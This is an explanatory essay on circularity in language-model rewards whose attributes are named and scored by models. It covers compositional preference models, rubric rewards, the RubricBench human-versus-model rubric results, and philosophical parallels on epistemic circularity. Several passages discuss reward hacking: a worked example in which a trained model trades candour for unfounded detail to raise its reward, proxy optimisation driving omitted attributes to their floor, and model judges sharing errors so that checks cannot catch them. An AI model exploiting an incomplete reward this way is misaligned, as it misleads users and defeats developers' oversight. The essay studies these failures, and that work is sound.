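# Circularity in rewards whose attributes are named and scored by language models

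## How a language model's attributes become a reward

Developers train language models partly by reward. The model writes an answer, a scoring system scores it with a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scoring systems judge each answer by named attributes, such as "is factually correct" or "provides enough detail", and combine the results, so people can see what the reward consists of. A language model usually does the judging, and in many recent systems a language model also writes the list of attributes.

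A reward may be circular when a language model both names and scores its attributes. If the model omits an attribute people care about, or fails to detect it in an answer, the reward may also miss it, and reading the list won't reveal the gap. The extent of this problem depends on which steps in building the reward people still control.

### Preference data and the single score

The raw material is usually pairwise preference data. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and a dataset collects thousands of such picks. A preference model is a model that developers fit to predict them. In the standard version, as Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs one number R for a prompt x and a response y, and assume that the gap between two such numbers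 fixes the probability of the choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Developers fit it by adjusting R to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. Only gaps matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. When developers use R to train another language model, R is called a reward model.

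This procedure does not recover the reasons behind a choice. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that preference data records choices without their rationale. Two responses differ in length, tone, accuracy, layout and much else at once, and any of these differences could explain a single choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet, but a Bradley–Terry model that uses general-purpose numerical features treats both as equally plausible causes.

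Developers can therefore compute a score but cannot check the reasons behind it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that traditional reward models offer little insight into why a response got its score. The models' predictions of which response raters prefer are also far from perfect. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The baseline versions all stayed below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Some of the shortfall may be noise in the raters' choices and some may be reasons that the models miss, but a single number doesn't show how much comes from each.

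### A compositional preference model, step by step

Go and colleagues replaced a single opaque score with a sum of readable parts. Their 2023 experiments used models that are long obsolete, but the construction is simple enough to follow by hand.

The researchers specified thirteen attributes in advance: helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, enough detail, bias, failure to consider individual preferences, repetitiveness, failure to consider context, and excessive length. Each attribute has its own prompt, made by inserting a short description of the attribute into a fixed template. The prompt includes the conversation and instructs a language model to judge, for instance, whether the reply "provides enough detail to be helpful", and to respond only with a number from 1 to 10, where 1 means too little detail and 10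 means very detailed. For negative attributes, 10 is the best score, so a reply that scores 10 for bias is not biased at all. The researchers added the length of the response as a fourteenth input, which can be measured without a language model.

Next they standardised the scores. For each attribute they subtracted the average over the training data and divided by the standard deviation, so that 0 means typical and 1 means one standard deviation above typical. They then took the difference between the two responses on every attribute and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a two-way outcome, to the human choices:

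$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c \,\big[r_c(x,y_1) - r_c(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Here r_c is the standardised score on attribute c and λ_c is its weight. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the opaque R replaced by a weighted sum. A language model produces the scores, and a regression fits the weights to people's choices. A large positive weight means that, with the other attributes equal, raters tended to pick the response with more of that attribute. A penalty on the weights (regularisation) keeps the regression from giving much weight to attributes that do little to predict those choices.

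In one published example, the question is what a person can create with Java programming. The first response explains that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer. The second is just the word "Robots". Go and colleagues give standardised scores for both responses on five attributes, with GPT-3.5 as the scoring model. The reward for each response is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the attribute's fitted weight.

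| Attribute | First response | "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.000 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| Considers context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

The contributions add up to about 0.93, and σ(0.93) is about 0.72, so these five attributes alone give a predicted chance of about 72% that a rater prefers the first response. The other nine inputs would shift that figure somewhat.

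The table makes the reward more transparent, since anyone can see that factuality contributed more than any other attribute listed, a little under half of the total. But this transparency doesn't ensure that the factuality score is right. The published factuality scores move in steps of about 0.28, so the two responses seem to be eight points apart on the ten-point scale. That would give "Robots" a 1 or a 2, close to what the prompt calls "egregiously incorrect". But people do program robots in Java, so a rater might well have called the answer terse rather than false. The raters' choices cannot correct that score because they affect only the weights, which are the same for every pair.

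Go and colleagues suggested, as future work, that language models might discover the attributes as well as score them. Several later systems do both.

### Proposer, scorer and combiner

Any reward of this kind involves a proposer that names the attributes, a scorer that rates a response on each one, and a combiner that turns the scores into one verdict. One language model can fill all three roles, but in the compositional preference model the researchers proposed the attributes, a language model scored the responses, and the logistic regression combined the scores. Clifford and colleagues call the same roles discoverer, annotator and executor in methods such as inverse constitutional AI, which condense a preference dataset into a short list of written principles.

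The combiner is the easiest of these to overlook. A list of attributes does not specify how to score an answer that is correct but rude, or short but incomplete. Clifford and colleagues kept lists of principles fixed, compared a language model's verdicts with a plain majority vote over the same principles, and found that the two agreed on only about three quarters of comparisons. The list is therefore only part of the reward. If the combiner is a regression, the trade-offs are visible in its weights, but if it is a language model that receives the list in a prompt, they are hidden inside a model again.

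### Attributes from people, weights from human choices

Today's systems differ in how many of these jobs they leave to people, and the compositional preference model is among those that leave the most. PrefPalette, a more recent example, predicts which comments the members of an online community will approve of. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) took its nineteen attributes from existing social science. Nine concern the manner of communication, among them formality, sarcasm and empathy, and ten come from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, among them security, tradition and benevolence. The weights come from votes on the discussion site Reddit and vary by community. Users of a forum for questions to historians favour verbosity, for example, while users of one for stories of malicious compliance favour sarcasm.

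Li and colleagues still relied heavily on a language model to teach small models to recognise each attribute. They had Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, rewrite comments at different levels of the attribute, then trained the small models to tell more from less. "Empathy" therefore means whatever the Llama model produces when asked for more empathy. This step can introduce blind spots into the scoring, but any gaps in the list of attributes come from the researchers, and a critic can challenge them using the theory the researchers cite.

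Unlike the compositional model, PrefPalette's preference model takes the comment itself as input alongside the nineteen attributes, so a quality that nobody named can still influence the prediction. Oprea and Bâra similarly add response length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt to a model that also takes the text as input. The attributes in these models therefore don't account for the whole score. In the compositional model they do, apart from length, so a quality missing from the list can affect the reward only through an attribute that happens to correlate with it.

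### Attributes from a model, weights from human choices

*From Weights to Words* uses a language model to name the attributes and people's choices to set their weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues start with pairs of options, such as two possible actions in a moral dilemma, and prompt the model Qwen3-32B to write reasons for choosing each side. The model then condenses these reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, each with a low and a high end, such as privacy, which runs from "public" to "private". The same model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit converts the comparisons into scores. A further regression links each dimension to a direction in a numerical representation of the text, so the researchers can score new options without prompting the model again. The researchers use people's choices only after these steps, fitting each participant's weights on the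 ten dimensions from twenty choices.

The language model in this pipeline proposes reasons a person could have for a choice, without access to any human choices. The reasons are then weighted using people's choices. In preregistered experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the model's dimensions still predicted held-out choices more accurately than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 and 6.8 percentage points respectively. They also did at least as well as the directions along which the options vary most. These results are evidence against a general claim that model-written attributes miss what influences people's choices.

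The case that matters most for rewards is language-model responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived fifteen dimensions for these, including conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, but ran no experiment with people on them. The dimensions covered 6% of the variation between options, compared with 15 to 17% in the other domains. Much of what varies between two answers may matter to nobody, so low coverage does not prove that something important is missing. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions "may inherit biases from the labeling LLM" and say that they did not audit them against an external taxonomy.

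The worry therefore extends to which attributes the model names. A regression on people's choices can shrink the weight of a useless attribute, but it cannot assign weight to one that is missing from the list. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this in two ways. It uses some human feedback to inform the criteria that a language model writes, and it mixes those criteria with measures from a bank of 48 existing ones before a regression on fewer than 100 human ratings sets the weights. If a model-written criterion correlates negatively with the ratings, the system drops it rather than giving it a negative weight, on the grounds that the model wrote it to track quality.

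### Attributes, scores and verdict from a model

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, often written for one prompt. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, single out the "atomic" form, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no check. A rubric reward is the number that results from applying such a list during training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as a weighted sum:

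$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where c_k is a criterion, s is the score that the response gets on it, and w_k is its weight. The form is close to that of the compositional preference model. The difference lies in where the weights come from, since nothing in the definition requires anyone to fit them to human choices.

*RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on improving the rubrics that language models write, uses the simplest method. A language model writes the criteria for a query, and a language model, prompted separately, marks the response pass or fail on each. The reward is the fraction of passes, so all criteria count equally. With four criteria, a response that passes on accuracy and completeness but fails on tone and layout gets 0.5, as does a response with the opposite results. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticise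 the common practice of adding up points, partly because different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward.

That formula includes no rater's choices. Human judgement can influence the reward only through whatever preference data was used to train the models that write and check the criteria. The worry about circularity is strongest here, because the reward is never fitted to people's preferences, so a mismatch with them would not show up as a bad fit. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds to the circularity by having the model in training write its own rubrics. The paper also addresses another side of the problem. It argues that earlier model-written criteria stayed largely within what the model already knew, and therefore treats rubric writing as a research task. Shan and Shao list improvement without external supervision among the attractions of rubrics,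 but also warn that updating rubrics and the trained model together risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

Rubric-based rewards differ in which parts come from people and which come from language models. *Autorubric* (2026) trains a small model on criteria that experts curated, an average of 7.44 per prompt, and leaves only the scoring to a language model. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains two models, one that writes the rubric and a judge that applies it, to reproduce pairwise preferences, so its reward also depends on recorded choices.

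Ryan and colleagues give a rough sense of what human ratings add by comparing their system, which fits its weights to those ratings, with DnA-Eval, in which a language model names three dimensions, sets their weights and scores them. With Qwen3-32B scoring in both, rank correlation with human ratings of chatbot helpfulness was 0.34 for the fitted system and 0.26 for DnA-Eval. On travel planning the two were about level, at 0.37 and 0.35, and with the weaker GPT-4o-mini the fitted system fell to −0.03 while DnA-Eval reached 0.19, though the error margins there are wide. The fitted system also had many more criteria to choose from, so its lead can't be attributed to the human ratings alone.

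## What is circular, and what human choices can correct

The worry about circularity combines three claims. First, when a language model writes the list of attributes, anything it leaves out gets no weight. Second, putting the word "helpful" on the list doesn't settle which answers are helpful, so in practice it means whatever the scorer rates highly. Third, developers often use a second language model to check whether the reward picked good answers, and a model with similar tendencies may approve the same mistakes.

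A reward can have one of these problems without the others. In the compositional preference model, people named the attributes, but a language model determined what each one meant. One version used GPT-3.5 and another used Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. Go and colleagues had each preference model pick the best of 16 answers, then asked Claude 2 whether that answer beat a random one from the same set. They chose Claude 2 because it had scored no attributes, which avoided possible "subtle preference leaks" from GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 version won 81% of these comparisons on HH-RLHF. But no person judged the answers, so the figure shows only how often one language model judged the answers selected by another model's scores to be better.

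Finding out how often models leave out criteria that people would include requires data, but some of the consequences of leaving them out follow from arithmetic.

### What fitted weights can repair

Suppose raters care about two properties of an answer, detail d and candour c, where a candid answer admits what it doesn't know. They value the two equally, so their overall valuation is u = d + c. Both properties have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and detailed answers tend to be less candid, with a correlation of −0.5. A language model wrote the list of attributes and named only detail. If developers could see u for each answer and fitted a reward λd to it by ordinary regression, they would get

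$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,d)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d) + \mathrm{Cov}(c,d)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)} = \frac{1 - 0.5}{1} = 0.5$$

The raters' own weight on detail is 1. The variance of u is 1 + 1 + 2(−0.5) = 1 and the variance of the reward is 0.5² = 0.25, so the reward explains a quarter of the variation in what raters value.

More ratings would estimate the weight of 0.5 more precisely but would not move it towards 1, because 0.5 gives the best prediction from detail alone. An answer with one more unit of detail has, on average, half a unit less candour, so raters value it half a unit more.

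Training can change what is usual. Suppose the model learns to fill its answers with precise figures it has no grounds for, gaining one unit of detail and losing two units of candour. The reward rises by 0.5 and u falls by 1. No other weight on detail solves this, because any positive weight rewards the change, a weight of zero rewards nothing, and a negative weight penalises answers that are both detailed and candid. If candour were on the list, the regression would give detail and candour weights of 1 each, and the same change would lower the reward by 1.

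Developers usually have raters' choices between pairs of answers rather than values of u. If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression gives detail a weight of about 0.39, because the unmeasured differences in candour act as extra noise, but the argument is otherwise the same. Omitting candour can also reverse the sign of the weight on detail. If raters cared three times as much about candour as about detail (u = d + 3c), the fitted weight on detail would be −0.5, and people who like detail would seem to dislike it. *AutoMetrics*, which drops model-written criteria that correlate negatively with ratings, would discard a criterion that raters want.

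Human choices can do more to correct what an attribute's score means. Suppose a scorer gives longer answers higher scores, so that its helpfulness score is h + 0.5ℓ, where h is what raters mean by helpfulness and ℓ is length. If length is also an input, a regression on the raters' judgements gives the score a weight of 1 and length a weight of −0.5, which cancels the scorer's bias. Go and colleagues included length, so their model can make this correction. It can also correct a scale that runs backwards. But the regression can remove a bias only to the extent that other attributes track it, so if the scorer favours answers that sound confident and nothing on the list tracks confidence, that bias remains.

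Choices can also convey only a limited amount of information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that optimises an approximation of its designer's true reward. The paper shows that if the designer sends a k-bit message, the approximation can contain at most k bits of information about the true reward. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the twenty choices from which Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted each participant's weights carried at most twenty bits about that person. The rest of the reward, including the names of the dimensions, came from what a language model had learned about people in general. That general knowledge is useful and probably explains why so few choices were enough to improve predictions, but twenty bits can correct very little of it.

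### The residual test

Developers with enough recorded choices can run a residual test to check for missing attributes. Using the same training comparisons, they fit the attribute model and an unrestricted preference model that takes the whole text of each answer as input. Then they compare the two models' predictions on choices that neither was fitted to. If the unrestricted model predicts better, something in the text influences raters that the attribute scores don't capture.

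In the example of detail and candour, suppose that both properties follow a bell curve and that raters always pick the answer with the higher u. A model that can detect only detail then predicts two thirds of the choices, and a model that can detect both properties predicts all of them. This gap of 33 points would be easy to notice, but its size depends heavily on how the two properties are correlated in the data, as the same calculation for other correlations shows.

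| Correlation between detail and candour | Weight on detail | Variation in u explained | Choices predicted from detail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 95% | 93% |

A model that gains one unit of detail and loses two of candour earns a reward equal to the weight on detail. A higher correlation between detail and candour shrinks the gap that the test measures but raises the reward for this harmful trade. At a correlation of 0.9, detail predicts candour so well that the gap shrinks to seven points, and noise in real choices would shrink it further. Yet half of what raters value is still missing from the list, and the harmful trade now earns 1.9 points instead of 0.5. The test measures how much an omission hurts prediction on existing answers, but training produces new answers in which the old correlation may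 no longer hold.

The test misses other omissions too. If no answer in the dataset invents a source, the comparisons can't show that raters object to invented sources. If a property decides one comparison in a hundred and the attribute model guesses on those, its accuracy drops by only half a percentage point, even if those are the medical questions. Raters' choices also can't reveal errors that the raters didn't spot. And the unrestricted model is usually a language model with an extra layer, so it may fail to detect the same property that the proposer failed to name, which leaves no gap between the two models.

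A small gap is informative only if the unrestricted model is good. Go and colleagues could have made a fair comparison, since they trained a standard preference model on the same data and from the same Flan-T5-XL that scored the attributes in one version of their system. But they reported win rates with the Claude judge rather than a residual test. On HH-RLHF, the attribute version won 74% of its comparisons and the standard model won 59%, while on the SHP dataset the two were level within the margin of error. An unrestricted model can lose this way when it fits quirks of a limited dataset, and then comparing against it can't show that the attributes left anything out.

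A large gap can also have causes other than a missing attribute. The scorer may apply a listed attribute badly. Or raters may favour flattering answers, in which case the unrestricted model predicts their choices better partly because it has learned a preference that developers would rather not reward. The test measures only the total shortfall, so someone still has to read the comparisons that the attribute model got wrong and work out what they have in common. If developers use the language model that wrote the list to do this, it may again miss a property it failed to name before.

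### When optimisation makes an omission costly

The harmful trade in the example was an assumption, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that under certain conditions an optimiser must eventually make such trades.

In their model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U(s) in a state s rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. An agent maximises a proxy utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. All these functions are continuous, and each attribute k has a minimum value b_k. Over time, the agent pushes the proxy to its highest feasible value, or increases it without bound if there is no highest value.

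If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute further, use the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

This need not be bad for the person, since the floor might be perfectly acceptable. The main theorem identifies when it is bad. It concerns the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as some level u:

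$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

The condition is that this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that complete optimisation brings the person's utility down to u or below. Since u can be any number, when the condition holds, lowering the floor can make the loss arbitrarily large.

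The proof starts with the states that are at least as good as u. Compactness ensures that one of them has the highest proxy score. From there the agent can still lower an omitted attribute and raise one in the proxy, unless the floor prevents it. This gives a feasible state with a higher proxy score than any acceptable state, so an agent that fully optimises the proxy ends up in a state worse than u. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition if costs and benefits add up separately across attributes and the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive amount.

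Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, the system can pass through the best state as it maximizes the proxy, but it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plot also rises, levels off and then falls. Designers who stopped watching during the rise would conclude that the proxy worked.

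The theorem is a reason to worry about any incomplete reward, whether a person or a model wrote its list of attributes. The thirteen attributes that Go and colleagues chose are surely incomplete too. To worry about model-written attributes in particular, we would need further evidence, either that models omit more than people do or that they omit the qualities that training is most likely to degrade.

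Some of the assumptions also fit language-model training only loosely. Detail and candour may not compete, in which case a model can improve one without giving up the other. The theorem requires a proxy that keeps rising, but a score that stops at 10 gives no reward for further gains. Developers also stop training long before optimisation is complete, a point that Marklund and colleagues treat as central. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that judges outcomes, including one learned from people's choices, but that the right limit on its capability gives valuable results. They also say that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that it remains unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

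Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, if it can. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in the person's utility, provided the proxy matches that utility with those values fixed. The second is for the person to keep replacing the proxy with one built from the attributes that matter most in the current state. This is guaranteed to work only if the agent never lowers an omitted attribute without raising the proxy, and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy.

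The person in this scheme can change the list of attributes as well as the weights, and the example of detail and candour shows why this matters. Suppose developers collect new comparisons between the original answers and the trained model's answers, which have one more unit of detail and two fewer of candour. Raters prefer the originals. A regression on these comparisons alone gives detail a weight of −1, so the reward no longer favours trading candour for detail, but it now favours vague answers whether or not they are candid. The new comparisons show that something is wrong, but to correct it someone has to add candour to the list.

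### Whether a model can check a model

Even if the list of attributes is complete, someone or something must still confirm that the reward works. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that when one language model evaluates another's output, the justification is "circular by construction". They divide software tools into three types: observers, such as sensors or database queries, which report the state of the world; computations, such as sorting, which transform existing observations; and generators, such as language models, which produce new claims. In their view, only observers and computations can supply evidence, and a system "launders" a claim when it accepts a generator's output as if it were an observation.

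Their theorem assumes that a system treats its own statements and its tools' outputs as the same type of thing, accepts any tool's output as an observation, and lets statements from language models affect which claims it accepts. They conclude that circular justification is inevitable under these assumptions, and that a better model doesn't help because it is still a generator. They present this as a logical result that needs no experiment, and limit it to systems that don't separate generators from observers.

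The assumptions nearly hold for a rubric reward when a model writes the criteria, a model scores the answers, and the training algorithm uses the scores as if they were correct. A reward fitted to people's choices doesn't come close to meeting them, because those choices add observations from outside the models.

Where the assumptions do hold, the proof shows only that one model's output helps to decide whether the system accepts another's, not that the output is uninformative. Two human witnesses also give the same type of evidence, and the value of the second depends on whether both would have made the same mistake. A scorer that marks whether an answer mentions a side effect takes the answer as its input, and developers can compare its marks with people's to work out how often it errs. Romanchuk and Bondar would still call the scorer a generator, but developers can use it once they know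 its error rate, just as people use thermometers once they know how large the errors are.

Philosophers have discussed the underlying problem for much longer. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many are true, but checking them requires perception. This makes the argument epistemically circular, because people who rely on its premises already assume in practice that perception is reliable. It isn't logically circular, since that conclusion isn't among the premises. Alston argues that the argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as a perceptual belief can be justified without prior proof that perception is reliable. But it can't rationally persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since that person would reject the premises. According to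 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he later compared such an argument to "a stone instead of bread", because a crystal ball, if reliable, could pass the same test.

Alston's more forgiving conclusion applies to what he calls basic sources of belief, such as perception, where any otherwise good argument that the source is reliable must rely on the source itself. Language-model scoring is not a basic source, because people can also read an answer, look up a claim in it or ask the user whether it helped. Developers who check a model only with a similar model do so because it's cheap, whereas nobody has an alternative to perception. People have less of an alternative to model scoring when answers are too long or technical for them to judge, and Go and colleagues expected unassisted human feedback to become harder as models improve.

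The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives a closer parallel. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. Each day she looks at it, believes the tank is as full as it shows, and notes that the gauge was right. After many days the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most agree that it shouldn't count as finding out that the gauge is reliable, even if it is.

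In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum explains the fault as a "no-lose investigation". Roxanne starts with no justification for trusting the gauge, knows in advance that nothing she does will count against it, and would still end up with justification if the gauge happened to be reliable. He argues that an inquiry that can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. A dipstick in the tank is the usual example of an independent check, because it could contradict the gauge.

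A judge, too, tests the scorer only if its verdict could have gone against the scorer. If developers ask the scoring model to mark the same answers again, they test its consistency, because random errors will show up as contradictions, but systematic errors will not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that vision would produce contradictions if it were randomly unreliable but not if it were consistently wrong.

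A different model helps to the extent that it makes different errors. If two scorers each mark a yes-or-no criterion correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of answers and are right on 94% of those. If they instead make exactly the same errors, they agree on every answer but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second scorer adds nothing. High agreement between models can therefore mean either that both are accurate or that both make the same errors, and only a comparison with something else can show which.

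### Thermometers without a standard

A rule against using any scorer that nobody has first proved reliable would exclude human raters along with language models. Philosophers have considered this rule for sources of belief in general, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it leads to scepticism. To prove a source reliable, people must know that some of its outputs are true, which requires a source they have already proved reliable, and so on.

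The history of measurement suggests a less drastic answer. According to the Diversity Reading List, the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is about how scientists came to trust thermometers without circular reliance on the thermometers themselves. NYU's lecture notes, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce his comparison of thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three agree at 0 and 100, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To find out which is right, a scientist would need to know the true temperature, which is what a thermometer is supposed to measure.

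Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that the boiling point of water, one end of the scale, was not yet a secure standard in the eighteenth century, and that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to bring order to thermometry. Chang calls the way out of the circularity epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, researchers start from an imperfect position and use the results of their inquiry to correct it.

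On this view, a language-model scorer or a panel of inconsistent raters can be useful before anyone has proved it reliable. But we can use instruments to correct one another only if their errors differ. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water disagreed because the liquids expand differently, and that disagreement revealed a problem that three identical mercury thermometers would have hidden. Language models that learned from much the same text, or from each other's output, may share errors that comparing their scores would not reveal. They may also agree on answers that everybody finds excellent or dreadful but disagree on those in between.

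Iteration also needs evidence from outside the instruments. For thermometers, this evidence comes from heat, which acts on mercury and water whatever anyone believes about them. For a reward, it can come from people's choices, checkable facts or what happens to users. Developers must be willing to revise the list of attributes in response, because otherwise each round only adjusts the weights.

Unlike the boiling water used to calibrate a thermometer, a language model's answers change during training, shifting towards whatever scores highly, including answers that the scorer overrates. A calibration on last month's answers may fail on this month's, so developers have to repeat it with fresh answers from the model they are training. Human raters provide a check that is independent of the models, and developers can add attributes when the raters' choices show that some are missing. That check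 is absent when one family of models writes the criteria, marks the answers and judges the outcome.

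## Criteria written by models and by people compared

Researchers can test whether language models write worse criteria than people by keeping the answers and the judge the same and changing only who writes the rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *RubricBench*. They measured how often each language-model judge picked the answer in a pair that people had preferred. The judges did this with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with a rubric that people wrote.

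### The pairs and the rubrics

The 1,147 pairs come from public collections of preferences and cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways. In some pairs, the instruction makes several demands, including unstated ones. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon even if the user doesn't say so. In others, the answer that people rejected looks better on the surface because it is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted, or more confident in tone. In a third group, language models reasoned badly when judging the pair, for instance by inventing a step or losing track of the instruction.

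Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral candidates, wrote the human rubrics. They saw the instruction but neither answer, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred answer. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no questions, usually four to six. Two annotators worked on each instruction independently, and a senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only the criteria they agreed on.

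### Accuracy under the three conditions

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Own minus none | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 6.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 3.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 4.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 1.6 | 27.3 |
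| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 2.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 3.1 | 22.1 |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than with none, and far better still with the human one. Stronger models have come out since, but within this set, stronger judges did not reliably have a smaller gap between their own rubric and the human one. GPT-5.1 gained slightly more from human rubrics than GPT-4o-mini did.

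More computation didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at around 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Yet Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with eight. Pooling many rubrics would have filled the gaps if the models left out criteria at random, so these results suggest that they leave out the same ones each time.

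The fault could still lie in how the judges apply a rubric. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs. The two people matched the recorded preference 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. Gemini scored 83% and 54% with the same rubrics. Changing who wrote the rubric therefore moved accuracy by about 30 points, and changing who applied it by 7 to 9. This directly supports the claim that a proposer's omissions carry through to the verdict, since people who followed the model's list went wrong too. The people did not judge any pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell how far Gemini's criteria pulled them from the choices they would have made unaided.

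The overall gap also hides large differences between kinds of task, as DeepSeek's results show.

| Task | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 32.3% | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| Chat | 26.5% | 61.3% | 79.7% |
| Coding | 46.9% | 58.7% | 92.6% |
| Science and mathematics | 56.0% | 55.6% | 89.2% |
| Safety | 33.8% | 31.3% | 95.0% |

On instruction following, DeepSeek's own rubrics came within about eight points of the human ones, which suggests that models can write useful criteria for some tasks. On science and mathematics, its rubrics didn't improve its performance, and on safety it did slightly worse with them than with no rubric. The safety set contains only about 80 pairs, but the result held across five methods of generating rubrics and three judge models. Accuracy on safety was between 25% and 39% with model-written rubrics and between 89% and 95%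 with human ones.

### An impossible request

A rubric can reverse a verdict. In one case, a user asks for generic Java code that converts queries from SQL, the standard language for relational databases, to MongoDB, which organises data differently. The user wants the code to "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic.

The first answer is a partial converter presented as complete. The second explains that full coverage isn't feasible and proposes to support a defined subset. The second wins under the human-written rubric, which requires an answer to acknowledge the problem, state what it supports and excludes, and implement the supported subset.

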